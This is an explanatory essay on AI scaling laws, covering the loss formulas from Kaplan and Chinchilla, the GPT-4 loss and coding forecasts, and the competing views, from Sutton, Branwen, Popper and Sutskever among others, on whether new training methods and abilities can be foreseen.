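# How far AI capabilities can be predicted from scaling laws, and how far they depend on training methods not yet discovered

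## Scaling laws and the two sources of AI progress

AI models improve for two reasons. Developers use more computation, data and parameters, and researchers, now with considerable help from AI systems, find better ways to train them. The effect of extra computation often follows a scaling law, a formula fitted to many small training runs that predicts a model's error from the resources used to train it. No comparable formula exists for better training methods. Researchers disagree about whether anyone can forecast them, and about how much future progress depends on methods not yet discovered.

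### Training a language model

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Almost all current models use some version of the same architecture, or layout of calculations, called the transformer.

Training begins with pretraining, which Greene (2026) describes in *Compression and Intelligence*. The developer starts with a model whose parameters are random and feeds it a sequence of text. The model assigns a probability to each token based on the tokens before it. A program then calculates how far off those probabilities were and adjusts the parameters to make the real text a little more probable. After billions or trillions of tokens, the model is a base model, which can continue a text plausibly but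 has not been separately trained to answer questions or follow instructions.

The pretraining loss measures how far off the model's predictions were. For a single token it is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the text reads "The capital of France is Paris" and the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.8, the loss on that token is 0.22. If the probability had been 0.01, the loss would be 4.6. The pretraining loss is the average over a large body of text, preferably text that was not in the training data. It is also called log-perplexity. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so a loss of 1.94 means a perplexity of about 7. On average, the model is then as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens.

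Post-training is everything developers do to the base model after pretraining. They may train it further on examples of good answers, and they use reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces attempts, a grader scores them, and the program adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Reasoning training is a kind of reinforcement learning that rewards the model for reaching correct answers after writing out its reasoning. According to Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, the reinforcement learning stage trains models to solve science problems, write code, and be helpful, honest and harmless assistants. Post-training does not affect pretraining loss, which is measured on the base model.

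Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A useful approximation for pretraining is C ≈ 6ND, where C is compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The factor of six arises because each parameter takes part in about two operations per token when the model makes its prediction (one multiplication and one addition), and calculating the adjustments to the parameters takes about four more.

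### The formulas of 2020 and 2022

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with anywhere from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text. When they plotted the losses on logarithmic axes, the points fell close to straight lines, which is the signature of a power law. Where only the number of parameters limits the model, the fitted line is

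L = (N_c / N)^0.076

where N_c is a constant that depends on how the researchers cut text into tokens and has no deeper meaning. The same form fits the amount of data, with an exponent of 0.095, and compute spent in the most efficient way, with an exponent of 0.050. These are small exponents. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95, and the next 5% reduction takes another doubling. The shape of the network mattered far less than its size: the ratio of width to depth could vary by a factor of 40 with only a slight effect on the loss.

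Lines like these cannot continue forever, because they head towards zero loss and nobody can predict language perfectly. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that their own formulas would contradict each other at roughly 9 × 10^23 FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, where the compute law predicts a lower loss than the data law allows. Two years later, developers were training models with nearly that much compute.

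Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, and fitted a formula with an explicit floor:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. After "the house was", even a perfect model cannot reliably predict whether the writer chose "big" or "large". A/N^α is the penalty for having a finite number of parameters, which keeps even a perfectly trained transformer from matching the ideal predictor. B/D^β is the penalty for training on a finite amount of text, in a finite number of steps. A and B scale the two penalties, while α and β set how quickly they shrink as the model and its training data grow.

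The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, they give

- parameter penalty: 406.4 / (7 × 10^10)^0.34 ≈ 0.083
- data penalty: 410.7 / (1.4 × 10^12)^0.28 ≈ 0.163
- loss: 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

To test their analysis, Hoffmann and colleagues trained exactly this model and named it Chinchilla. An earlier model, Gopher, had used about the same compute, but with 280 billion parameters and only 300 billion tokens, for which the formula gives a loss of 1.99. As expected, Chinchilla beat Gopher on nearly every evaluation, including a broad set of exam questions (67.6% against 60.0%).

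The two studies disagreed about how to use more compute. With ten times as much, Kaplan and colleagues would have made the model 5.5 times larger and used 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues would have multiplied both by about 3.2, a change in training method that saved compute without new hardware. Part of the discrepancy came from the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the parameters and which developers normally lower as training proceeds. Kaplan and colleagues had lowered it on the same schedule regardless of the length of the run, which made training on less data look worse than it was. Their straight lines therefore fit the models they had trained well but poorly predicted the best model one could train.

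The 2022 constants needed correction as well. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from the position and colour of the dots in one of the original figures, then fitted the same formula again. They obtained E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding β to two decimals in the published text had added to the error. The correction raises Chinchilla's predicted loss only from 1.94 to 1.97, but it reduces the estimated room for improvement by about a third. The part of the loss above the floor, which training with more resources could still remove, falls from 0.25 to 0.16.

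The floor also applies to only one kind of text. Code is far more predictable than prose, and Chinchilla encodes a standard sample of it at 0.34 bits per byte, compared with about 0.67 for ordinary web pages. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) describes how OpenAI measured 13 of its base models on a fixed sample of its own code. The table in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists GPT-4o at about 0.904. Because that figure is for code, it is not comparable with 1.94, and it does not mean that GPT-4o has fallen below the floor of 1.69.

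### Moving along the curve and moving the curve

Only N and D vary in the 2022 formula. Its five constants reflect everything else about the training, including the transformer architecture, the mixture of text, the way the text is split into tokens, the procedure for adjusting parameters, and the practice of showing the model most of the text no more than once. Changing any of these may change the constants. For example, Kaplan and colleagues trained LSTMs, an older architecture, on the same text as their transformers. The LSTMs did equally well on tokens near the start of a passage but worse on later ones.

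A new training method therefore changes the curve that a developer moves along by adding compute. In a hypothetical example, a better way of filtering the training text cuts B by a quarter and leaves the other published constants unchanged.

| Training run | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Loss from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old method | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 | 1.94 |
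| Old method, ten times the compute | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^24 | 1.86 |
| New method, original compute | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 | 1.90 |
| New method, ten times the compute | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^24 | 1.84 |

Anyone with the formula could have calculated the second row before spending the money. Nobody could have predicted the third row before trying the filter, because the new value of B can't be worked out from the old runs. Once the filter exists, a few small runs are enough to refit the constants, and the fourth row can again be predicted by extrapolation.

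Both kinds of improvement can be measured in compute. To lower the loss from 1.94 to 1.90 with the old method, a developer would need about 3.3 times the compute, split evenly between parameters and data. That factor is the new method's compute-equivalent gain, and it can vary with scale. If a method raised β from 0.28 to 0.29 instead of cutting B, it would be equivalent to using 2.3 times as much data in a run of 14 billion tokens and 3.2 times as much in a run of 140 trillion. Because this gain is scale-dependent, a researcher who measured it only in a small experiment would underestimate its value in larger runs.

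Outsiders usually see only the combined result of compute and better methods. Sam McCandlish, who led the 2020 study with Jared Kaplan and is now chief architect at the AI company Anthropic, said in December 2026 that people tend to overestimate the compute behind its models. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report by 机器之心, he put most of the Claude models released that year below 10^26 FLOP each, and many well below. These included models that advanced the frontier. One would expect such overestimates if better methods had shifted the curve while observers still used an old one to estimate compute.

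Even progress along a fixed scaling curve depends on careful tuning. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and varied how hard they searched for good hyperparameters, the settings (such as the learning rate) that people choose before training. They found no visible law when they tried 4 combinations of settings per model size, but an accurate one when they tried 256. A developer who tunes badly at one size will therefore mispredict performance at the next. There is also no accepted theory of why scaling laws hold. Kaplan and colleagues wrote in 2020 that without one it was hard to tell when to trust their laws, and *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still treats the reason for the power law as an open question.

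### Loss, scores, untested abilities and dates

People who argue about whether AI progress is predictable are often forecasting different things. Loss is the easiest to forecast, because developers can use a scaling law to predict it for a given training method and compute budget, then check the prediction when the run ends.

Predicting task scores requires a further step, from the loss to the share of exam questions or programming problems that a model gets right. Post-training affects this step. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same pretraining loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149 and attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. Even a perfect scaling law for loss would not have predicted that gain.

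Scores like these combine many tests because models soon do too well on any single benchmark for it to tell them apart. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI, uses a statistical model described in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) fitted it to 1,324 results from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks. It gives each AI model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, on the same scale. When the two are equal, the expected score is 50%, and as capability rises above difficulty, the expected score climbs towards 100% along an S-shaped curve. The scale's zero point and unit size are conventions. Epoch AI puts GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150 and GPT-5.4 Pro, from March 2026, at about 159. Ho and colleagues concede that no single number really captures what a model can do, and they found that Claude models did better than predicted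 on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images.

The time horizon, a measure from the evaluation organisation METR, uses a more natural unit, human working time. A model with a horizon of two hours completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The two measures largely agree. In the data of Ho and colleagues, estimated capability accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon.

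Abilities that nobody has tested yet are harder to predict, because there are no earlier scores to extrapolate from. Kaplan and colleagues compared the problem to economics in 2020: smooth growth in total output doesn't show which inventions produced it, and a smooth fall in loss might likewise hide abrupt changes in what models can do. Researchers still disagree about whether such emergent abilities are real.

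The formula alone can't predict when a model will reach a given loss, because it has no term for time. That forecast also requires knowing how fast developers will add compute and when researchers will find better methods. Many forecasters avoid the problem by extending a line through past results. Ho and colleagues, for example, found that the best models gained about 0.55 units a year on their scale, close to the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Such a line combines both sources of progress. It can be accurate for years without anyone knowing how much each contributed, and forecasters can't use it to tell in advance whether either will speed up or stop.

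There are three competing views of how predictable AI progress is. The first is that AI systems owe their intelligence mostly to one simple process, training ever better predictors of text, so anyone who tracks compute and loss can see the broad course of progress in advance. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) comes close to this view. The second is that curves of compute and loss leave out the important facts. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a remark by Eliezer Yudkowsky that suggested this view, to the effect that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. The third is that no one can foresee a particular discovery, but so many people and machines are looking for improvements that, taken together, improvements arrive at a fairly steady rate, which a forecaster can estimate from the past.

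## The view that scale makes progress predictable

The argument that scale makes AI progress predictable has four steps.

1. Loss falls smoothly as training compute grows, over many factors of ten.
2. A model with lower loss is more capable on a broad range of tasks, including ones nobody trained it for.
3. Compute depends on chips, electricity and money, which companies plan years ahead.
4. So anyone who knows how much compute is coming can project roughly how capable AI will be.

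The first step passed an early test in 2020, when OpenAI built GPT-3. It had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as GPT-2, and took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay from that year, the writer Gwern Branwen admitted expecting trouble because results from several medium-sized models had suggested that the curves were starting to bend, and that further scaling might be hard to justify by 100 billion parameters. But GPT-3's loss followed the same trend as that of the smaller models. Branwen named Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, both then at OpenAI, among the few people who really believed in scaling.

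For the supply of compute, Branwen cited the roboticist Hans Moravec, who had extrapolated hardware prices decades earlier. Moravec expected computers cheap enough for insect-level AI in the 2010s and for the first systems approaching human level in the 2020s, and Branwen judged those dates to be holding up. Branwen's 2022 follow-up, *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, listed what could disrupt this projection. A recession would only delay progress, because hardware would keep improving and developers could catch up later. A Chinese invasion of Taiwan could damage chip factories and set the industry back by years. The compute projection therefore depends on politics, as almost any industrial forecast does.

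The second step is the most contested. *larger language models may disappoint you*, a sceptical essay written after GPT-3, reconstructs the enthusiasts' argument, which starts from the premise that loss will keep falling. The essay predicted that larger models would get better at producing text that sounded like abstract reasoning but that little would come of it, a forecast that later models proved wrong.

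### Why better prediction should bring ability

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made a short case for this view in November 2026. He thinks most techniques in modern AI only harness intelligence that comes from a much simpler process, training a compressor on a very large body of data, even though from a distance AI looks like ordinary software with a separate technique for each ability. He therefore considers progress in training better compressors the key to understanding the course of AI.

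Predicting text and compressing it are the same problem. Suppose two people have copies of the same language model, and one wants to send the other a text in as few bits as possible. With a standard coding scheme, a token to which the model gave probability p takes about −log₂ p bits. The word "Paris" takes a third of a bit if the model gave it a probability of 0.8, and 6.6 bits if the model gave it 0.01. The length of the message is the model's total loss on the text, converted to bits, so a model with lower loss makes a smaller file.

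None of this explains why compression should require intelligence. Branwen argued that a model exhausts the easy patterns in text early, and can then improve only by learning harder ones. The rough stages are these:

| Loss, in bits per character | What the model has learned |
|---|---|
| 8 | Nothing |
| about 5 | How often each letter and the space occur |
| 3 to 4 | Spelling, common words and punctuation |
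| just under 3 | Which words tend to occur together |
| about 2 | Sentences that begin to make sense |
| 1 to 2 | Passages that sound human for a few sentences |
| about 0.7 | As much as a human reader who guesses the next character |

The later stages reduce loss very little. A model that picks "he" or "she" at random after a woman's name has a loss less than 0.02 bits per character higher than one that always gets it right, yet any reader would notice the mistake. Errors in logic, or about who in a story is still alive, add even less to the loss. On this view, the last small reductions in loss are the valuable ones because they require something like understanding.

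For a small model, memorising is a better strategy than understanding. A network can probably store tens of thousands of sums in the space that a general method of addition would take up. But it can't store every sum on the internet, so with enough data, predicting with the general method takes less space.

Branwen had long found no flaw in this reasoning but remained unconvinced, because the necessary text might not exist, or a model might use all its capacity on surface detail and never learn the harder patterns. GPT-3 changed Branwen's mind. It could translate, do arithmetic and unscramble anagrams after seeing a few examples in its prompt, though its developers had trained it only to predict the next token.

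Branwen then used the curve to project that a model with 1,000 times GPT-3's compute would have a loss of about 1.24, compared with 1.73 for GPT-3. Branwen didn't know what such a model would be able to do, and knew of nobody who did. In the essay, Branwen also mistakenly thought that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss, from 3.3 to 1.73, but 3.3 is in bits and 1.73 is in natural-logarithm units. In the same units, GPT-2's loss was about 2.3, so the loss fell by only a quarter. The jump in ability from GPT-2 to GPT-3 therefore came with a smaller fall in loss than Branwen believed, which makes it even harder to guess what the next fall would bring.

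### The GPT-4 predictions

The best single demonstration that scale is predictable is from 2023. A model as large as GPT-4 costs too much to tune by trial and error, so OpenAI's engineers developed training methods that behaved predictably across sizes and used small runs to forecast the large one. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the formula they fitted to the smaller models:

L(C) = aC^b + c

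OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss with the formula L(C) = aC^b + c, where C is training compute, b is negative, and c is the floor below which loss cannot fall. It measured loss on its own code, which it had kept out of the training data. It made the forecast shortly after the training run began, without using any partial results, and the forecast was highly accurate.

The GPT-4 Technical Report is less clear about how far OpenAI extrapolated. The abstract says the smaller models used no more than a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and the main text says they used 1,000 to 10,000 times less. The passage on loss says "at most 10,000x less compute", which, read literally, sets a minimum for the models' compute but no maximum. These statements fit together best if the largest model used to forecast loss had about a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and the largest used to forecast coding performance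 had about a thousandth. Outsiders can't check this because OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size and compute and plotted every model's compute as a fraction of GPT-4's.

The coding forecast used HumanEval, a set of short programming problems in Python. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. OpenAI found that, approximately,

−(average of log pass rate) = αC^(−k)

where α and k are positive constants. A smooth curve of this kind can produce large gains in the score. In a hypothetical case, suppose the left-hand side is 3.0 for a small model and shrinks by 30% with every tenfold increase in compute. After three such increases it is about 1.03, and the typical pass rate (the geometric mean) has risen from 5% to 36%.

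OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them, and registered its predictions before training ended. The report shows a very accurate forecast for the third-easiest group. The other forecasts were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems. This success is real but narrow, because the method works only for problems that every model in the fit solves at least once, given enough attempts. If small models never solve a problem, there is no pass rate above zero to extrapolate from, and a new ability would first appear on those problems. OpenAI also didn't report an advance forecast for the result that attracted the most attention, a simulated bar exam on which GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test takers and GPT-3.5 around the bottom 10%.

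Larger models do worse on some tasks, a pattern called inverse scaling. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes one such task, Hindsight Neglect, which asks whether a bet was worth taking. If someone accepts a 90% chance of losing $100 for a 10% chance of winning $10, and happens to win, the bet was still a bad one. But the prompt begins with solved examples in which every good bet won and every bad bet lost, so a model can wrongly learn to judge bets by their outcomes. Earlier models had become worse at this task as they grew, so anyone extending the trend would have expected GPT-4 to do worse again, but it did better. OpenAI gave this as an example of an ability that remained hard to predict.

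### Why new methods are supposed to follow compute

A scaling law holds for one training method, so anyone who projects AI progress from compute also has to explain how new methods arise. They usually say that researchers find new methods once there is enough compute to make them work.

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) drew this conclusion from 70 years of AI research. Chess researchers spent years building human understanding into their programs, and then a program that relied on massive search beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. In speech recognition, systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract lost to statistical ones that did much more computation. Sutton thought researchers kept making the mistake of relying on human knowledge because they worked as if their computing power were fixed, which would make such knowledge almost the only way to improve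 a system. But far more computation becomes available not long after a typical project ends. The methods that last are general ones that can use it, and Sutton named search and learning as two that seem to do so without limit.

Branwen made the same point: "We built the compute, and the algorithms did come". The 2020 essay also quotes Sutskever as saying that the ideas behind large neural networks already existed, but the data, compute and conviction to combine them were missing. Two years later, Branwen reread old papers and found some with ideas that were right but came too early. Some, for instance, had trained one model on several kinds of data at once, but without enough data and compute to make it work, and minor adjustments to older designs had performed better. If that is typical, good ideas are plentiful and most of them just need better hardware.

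Post-training also partly fits this account. OpenAI found that GPT-4's base model did as well on multiple-choice exam questions as the version trained further on human feedback, and concluded that its exam ability came mainly from pretraining. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, similarly says that pretraining gives a model knowledge, post-training lets it access that knowledge, and the software around the model lets it apply that knowledge.

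The history supports forecasting less than it appears to. Sutton noted that Go followed the same course as chess, 20 years later. Some of that delay may have been due to a shortage of compute, because Go is a much larger game, but nobody in 1997 could have predicted the date from a chart of computing costs. Methods may well follow compute eventually, but a forecaster also needs to know how long they take. Sutton's examples also all come from fields where methods that relied on computation eventually succeeded, so they can't show how often compute becomes available and no such method follows.

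Branwen's account of the transformer has a similar gap. Branwen thinks older recurrent networks would probably have worked as well, and that the transformer's advantage was mostly efficiency. But in the comparison by Kaplan and colleagues, recurrent LSTMs fell behind on later tokens, which suggests the advantage went beyond efficiency. Even if it was only efficiency, a forecaster in 2016 would have needed to know how large the gain would be, which could not be calculated from scaling laws for recurrent networks.

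In 2020 Branwen contrasted this view with a "weak" scaling hypothesis, which he attributed to the AI company DeepMind. It holds that compute is necessary, but that researchers also have to invent the right algorithms piece by piece, much as if copying the parts of a mammal's brain. Someone who accepts the weak version can forecast how well each piece will scale once it exists, but not when the next piece will be invented.

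### What would count against it

The simplest evidence against the view would be a large, well-tuned run whose loss was far above the forecast. One such run wouldn't settle much, because bad tuning has the same effect, but several at different companies would. Falling loss over the years is weaker evidence for the view than it may seem. OpenAI's recent chart plots loss against dates, and Raschka wanted the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. With only dates on that axis, readers can't separate the effect of compute from that of new methods.

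Evidence that models with lower loss are no more capable would also count against the view. In the table published by oaoage, GPT-4.5 has a lower loss on OpenAI's code than the reasoning model o3 (0.876 against 0.902), but also a lower capability score (137 against 149). A defender can fairly reply that only o3 had reasoning training. GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o both lacked it, and the one with the lower loss scored ten points higher. So loss may predict how strong a model is before the later stages of training, which is roughly what Jared Kaplan claimed in December 2026.

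That defence weakens the view considerably if the later stages of training account for much of the progress. In November 2026, Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* compared reasoning models with public parameters. At a fixed pretraining loss, their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose about 52% as fast as the best open models' scores did overall, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% to 75%. Ivanov was unsure whether the result carries over to the leading companies' private models. If it does, someone who tracks only loss misses about half of the progress. A supporter of the view could still answer that reinforcement learning is another way to use compute and has its own curve, but would then have to show that this curve is as reliable as the one for pretraining.

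The claim that methods follow compute is the hardest to test, because its defenders can describe almost any successful method afterwards as a way of using compute. A long period in which compute grew and nobody found a good use for it would count against the claim, as would an important method that would have run on much older hardware if anyone had thought of it. Branwen conceded in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that nobody had expected diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, to take over image generation after 2020, and that nobody had explained why they did, even in hindsight. Branwen expected at least one more surprise of that kind within two years, a forecast that could not have been made from a scaling curve, and later decided that the surprise had been the public's reaction to ChatGPT.

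## The view that new abilities and methods cannot be foreseen

A forecaster who knew exactly how much compute was coming and how far it would lower the loss would still face two obstacles. First, nobody has a formula that turns a loss into a list of abilities. Second, some abilities may depend on an idea that nobody has had yet, and nobody can describe such an idea in detail without already having it. People often combine these arguments, but they need separate answers, because better measurement might one day connect loss to abilities but wouldn't supply a missing idea.

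### From loss to particular abilities

Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who helped work out the scaling laws, also co-wrote *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022). They and their colleagues accepted that, with scale, loss falls predictably and average performance over many tasks tends to improve, but they denied that anyone could tell in advance which specific things a model would be able to do. They compared the problem to the weather, where a season's average is easier to predict than a particular day.

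Their explanation was that any one task is a tiny part of what a model predicts. Suppose the answers to three-digit sums make up one token in a million. If the model's probability for the right answer rises from 1% to 80%, the loss on those tokens falls by 4.4, but the average loss falls by only 0.0000044. Someone tracking an average loss of 1.94 would need six decimal places to notice that the model had learned to add. In the GPT-3 family, accuracy on such sums was below 1% in models with fewer than 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. Researchers dispute whether jumps like that are real or an effect of the scoring, but a gradual improvement would be just as hard to see in the average loss.

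Abilities can also go unnoticed after training, because people can test only for what they have thought of. Ganguli and colleagues gave the example of AI Dungeon, a video game whose developers had adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing. With the right inputs, players got the model to discuss any subject.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, drew a stronger conclusion in *AI scaling myths*, a 2024 essay on their site AI as Normal Technology. They argued that scaling laws describe perplexity, which hardly matters to users, and that no law governs the new abilities users care about. Larger models had so far brought new abilities, but Narayanan and Kapoor saw no regularity that justified expecting this to continue indefinitely. They leaned towards the view that models can do little beyond the tasks in their training data, though they called the evidence incomplete.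 If that view is right, more data will stop helping once it adds no new tasks.

They went too far in dismissing perplexity, since Ganguli and colleagues had found that it loosely tracks average performance. They also conceded in a footnote that emergent abilities would be predictable if someone found a measure that changes smoothly, though they thought finding one would be hard for tasks that combine several skills. OpenAI had found such a measure for most of its short programming problems a year earlier. So abilities are hard to predict at least partly because of how people measure them, and better measures could make them easier to predict.

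Some critics also predict which abilities will not appear. In Fortune (2025), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus repeated his argument from 2022 that the measures that improve with scale do not capture genuine comprehension. Narayanan and Kapoor saw virtually no chance that scaling alone would lead to artificial general intelligence. The argument from loss does not support these predictions, because if nobody can tell from a model's loss which abilities will appear, nobody can use it to rule any out.

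Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of AI for more than two decades, made the argument most bluntly when he said of OpenAI's November 2026 loss chart that no one had predicted "which capabilities would fall where on this y-axis". His complaint is a little unfair, because the axis shows loss on OpenAI's private code, and outsiders could hardly make predictions on a scale they had never seen. But Branwen, who had a curve for ordinary text in 2020, didn't know what abilities a lower loss would bring either.

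A more serious difficulty is that, as Mowshowitz pointed out, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same pretraining loss on the same chart, although almost three years separate them. The gain in ability came mainly from post-training, as it did between GPT-4o and o3. A table matching losses to abilities could therefore hold only for a given set of post-training methods, and its author would also need to know which methods are coming.

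### Popper's argument about future knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper thought that kind of knowledge was impossible. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he attacked theories, such as Marx's, that claim to have found the laws of history and to predict its course from them. McDonough (2021), in *Popper’s Argument against Spengler’s “Historicism”*, sets out the argument in five steps:

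1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge.
3. Therefore no one can predict the future course of history.
4. Therefore there can be no theoretical history to match theoretical physics.
5. Therefore historicism, which aims at such a theory, collapses.

Steps 1 and 2 are the premises, and hardly anyone disputes step 1. McDonough's example is Malthus, who predicted mass starvation from population growth and limited resources, and could not have known what people would later learn about producing food. The equivalent premise for AI is that new training methods strongly influence what models can do. That is clearly true to some degree, and researchers can measure how strong the influence has been.

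The argument depends on step 2. Anyone who could state today exactly what people will discover tomorrow would have discovered it today. For example, a person who could have fully specified the transformer in 2016 would have invented it a year early. Popper found this convincing but admitted it was not a proof, and he offered a more formal version elsewhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* summarizes the core of that version as the claim that no scientific predictor, human or otherwise, can predict its own future results, so no society can scientifically predict its own future knowledge.

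But this reason does not fully support step 2. "The growth of knowledge" can mean what people discover, or how much they discover and how fast. Popper's argument rules out predicting the content of a discovery in detail, but not the rate at which discoveries arrive. A patent office can estimate how many applications it will receive next year without knowing what any of them will contain. Similarly, a forecaster can predict that within a year better methods will halve the compute needed to reach a given loss, without knowing what those methods will be. Such a forecast is coherent even if it turns out to be wrong.

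Popper's argument also does not rule out scaling laws. *Can we predict the future course of history?*, by naimisha_forest, quotes a passage from the same preface in which Popper allowed predictions that certain developments will occur under certain conditions. A scaling law gives this kind of prediction.

The argument also does not apply to someone who already has the idea. A company with an unpublished method can predict quite well what the public will learn in a year, so some advances in AI surprise only outsiders.

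Popper distinguished laws, which hold universally, from trends, which can stop or reverse when the conditions behind them change. A steady rate of discovery is a trend, so a forecast that extends it could fail. Narayanan and Kapoor gave two examples of trends that stopped. Processor clock speeds levelled off in the 2000s, when manufacturers decided that further increases were too costly and mostly pointless, and aeroplanes stopped getting faster in the 1970s, largely because the market preferred fuel efficiency. Neither trend line showed that it was about to flatten, although someone who also followed costs might have had some warning.

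Expert opinion about a trend can be just as unreliable. Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor described in *Is AI progress slowing down?* how the AI industry had expected model scaling to continue for the foreseeable future, until three news reports in quick succession said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had run into problems with their next models. OpenAI's pretraining loss later began to improve again with GPT-5.3, so people who took the reports to mean that pretraining progress had ended were also wrong.

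### What a list from 2016 left out

Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, gives the best-known kind of evidence for this view. In 2016 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, published a table in the *Harvard Business Review* of what AI could and couldn't do. The table included none of the abilities that seemed most important in 2025, which were answering questions, understanding written passages, generating images, programming and mathematics.

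Erdil thinks economists have repeatedly and wrongly assumed that future AI will be a better version of present AI. In 2013 Frey and Osborne wrote that what computers could do depended on a programmer's ability to write rules for every contingency. Deep learning then produced systems that perform tasks without anyone understanding their internal calculations. The next popular idea was that AI systems were "prediction machines", which described the leading methods of the mid-2010s well but generative AI badly. Erdil thinks Acemoglu's 2024 estimate, that AI would add about 0.7% to economic output over ten years, makes the same mistake. Erdil says the estimate is reasonable for "LLMs, but better", but not for systems that can do things no current model can.

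The table is weaker evidence than it seems, because Ng was describing the AI of 2016, not forecasting 2025, and researchers were already working on machine reading and image generation. The table also covers only abilities that exist and seem important in 2025, so it leaves out those that people expected and didn't get, such as domestic robots. A fair test would compare a list of predictions, including those that failed, with what happened.

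Erdil still thinks extrapolation is often reliable for tasks that AI can already do at some minimal level, which fits the success of OpenAI's GPT-4 forecasts. For tasks that AI can't do at all, Erdil would base forecasts on how difficult the tasks are and what resources the human brain needs for them. This leads Erdil to expect faster progress than extrapolators do, and the difficulty of foreseeing abilities is no reason to expect them to arrive slowly.

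### The ideas that critics think are missing

Several prominent researchers believe that current methods lack something essential. One is Ilya Sutskever, who was among the few early believers in scaling and left OpenAI in 2024 to found Safe Superintelligence. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Ilya Sutskever* (November 2025), that 2012 to 2020 was an age of research, that 2020 to 2025 was an age of scaling, and that the field was now returning to research "just with big computers". He said that a hundred times more scale would make a difference, but he didn't believe it would transform everything.

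Sutskever thinks current models lack generalisation, the ability to apply what one has learned to new situations. He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and wins, but has a less successful career than a talented classmate who practised for 100. Evolution might explain why people learn to see or walk so easily, but it can't easily explain why they learn mathematics and programming so well, since neither existed until recently. He infers that people have a better way of learning, and that machines could have it too, unless neurons do more computation than researchers think. He said he had opinions about the principle behind it but would not discuss them.

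Sutskever also uses the field's history to challenge the claim that methods follow compute. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the deep learning boom in 2012, took two graphics processors to train, and no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64. He thinks researchers in the 1990s had good ideas but lacked the computers to demonstrate them, whereas now they have the computers and there are "more companies than ideas". Patel objected that the transformer became standard only after people had tested it at larger and larger scales, and Sutskever agreed. So finding an important method may take little compute while showing that it is important takes a lot, and a forecaster who tracks compute would learn more about when methods can be proven than about when they will be found.

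Three days after the interview appeared, Sutskever qualified it. According to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025), he wrote that scaling current methods would keep bringing improvements, but that something important would still be missing. By July 2026 he wanted to scale up his own research, which he described as "worthy of scaling up" in SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026). NVIDIA (2026) announced an investment in his company and a deal that would increase its compute by an order of magnitude. Nvidia said it had seen the company's secret research and that the company had reached significant milestones, but Nvidia is both an investor and the supplier of the chips. The company had not yet released a notable model or paper, so outsiders could not judge whether he had found the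 missing principle.

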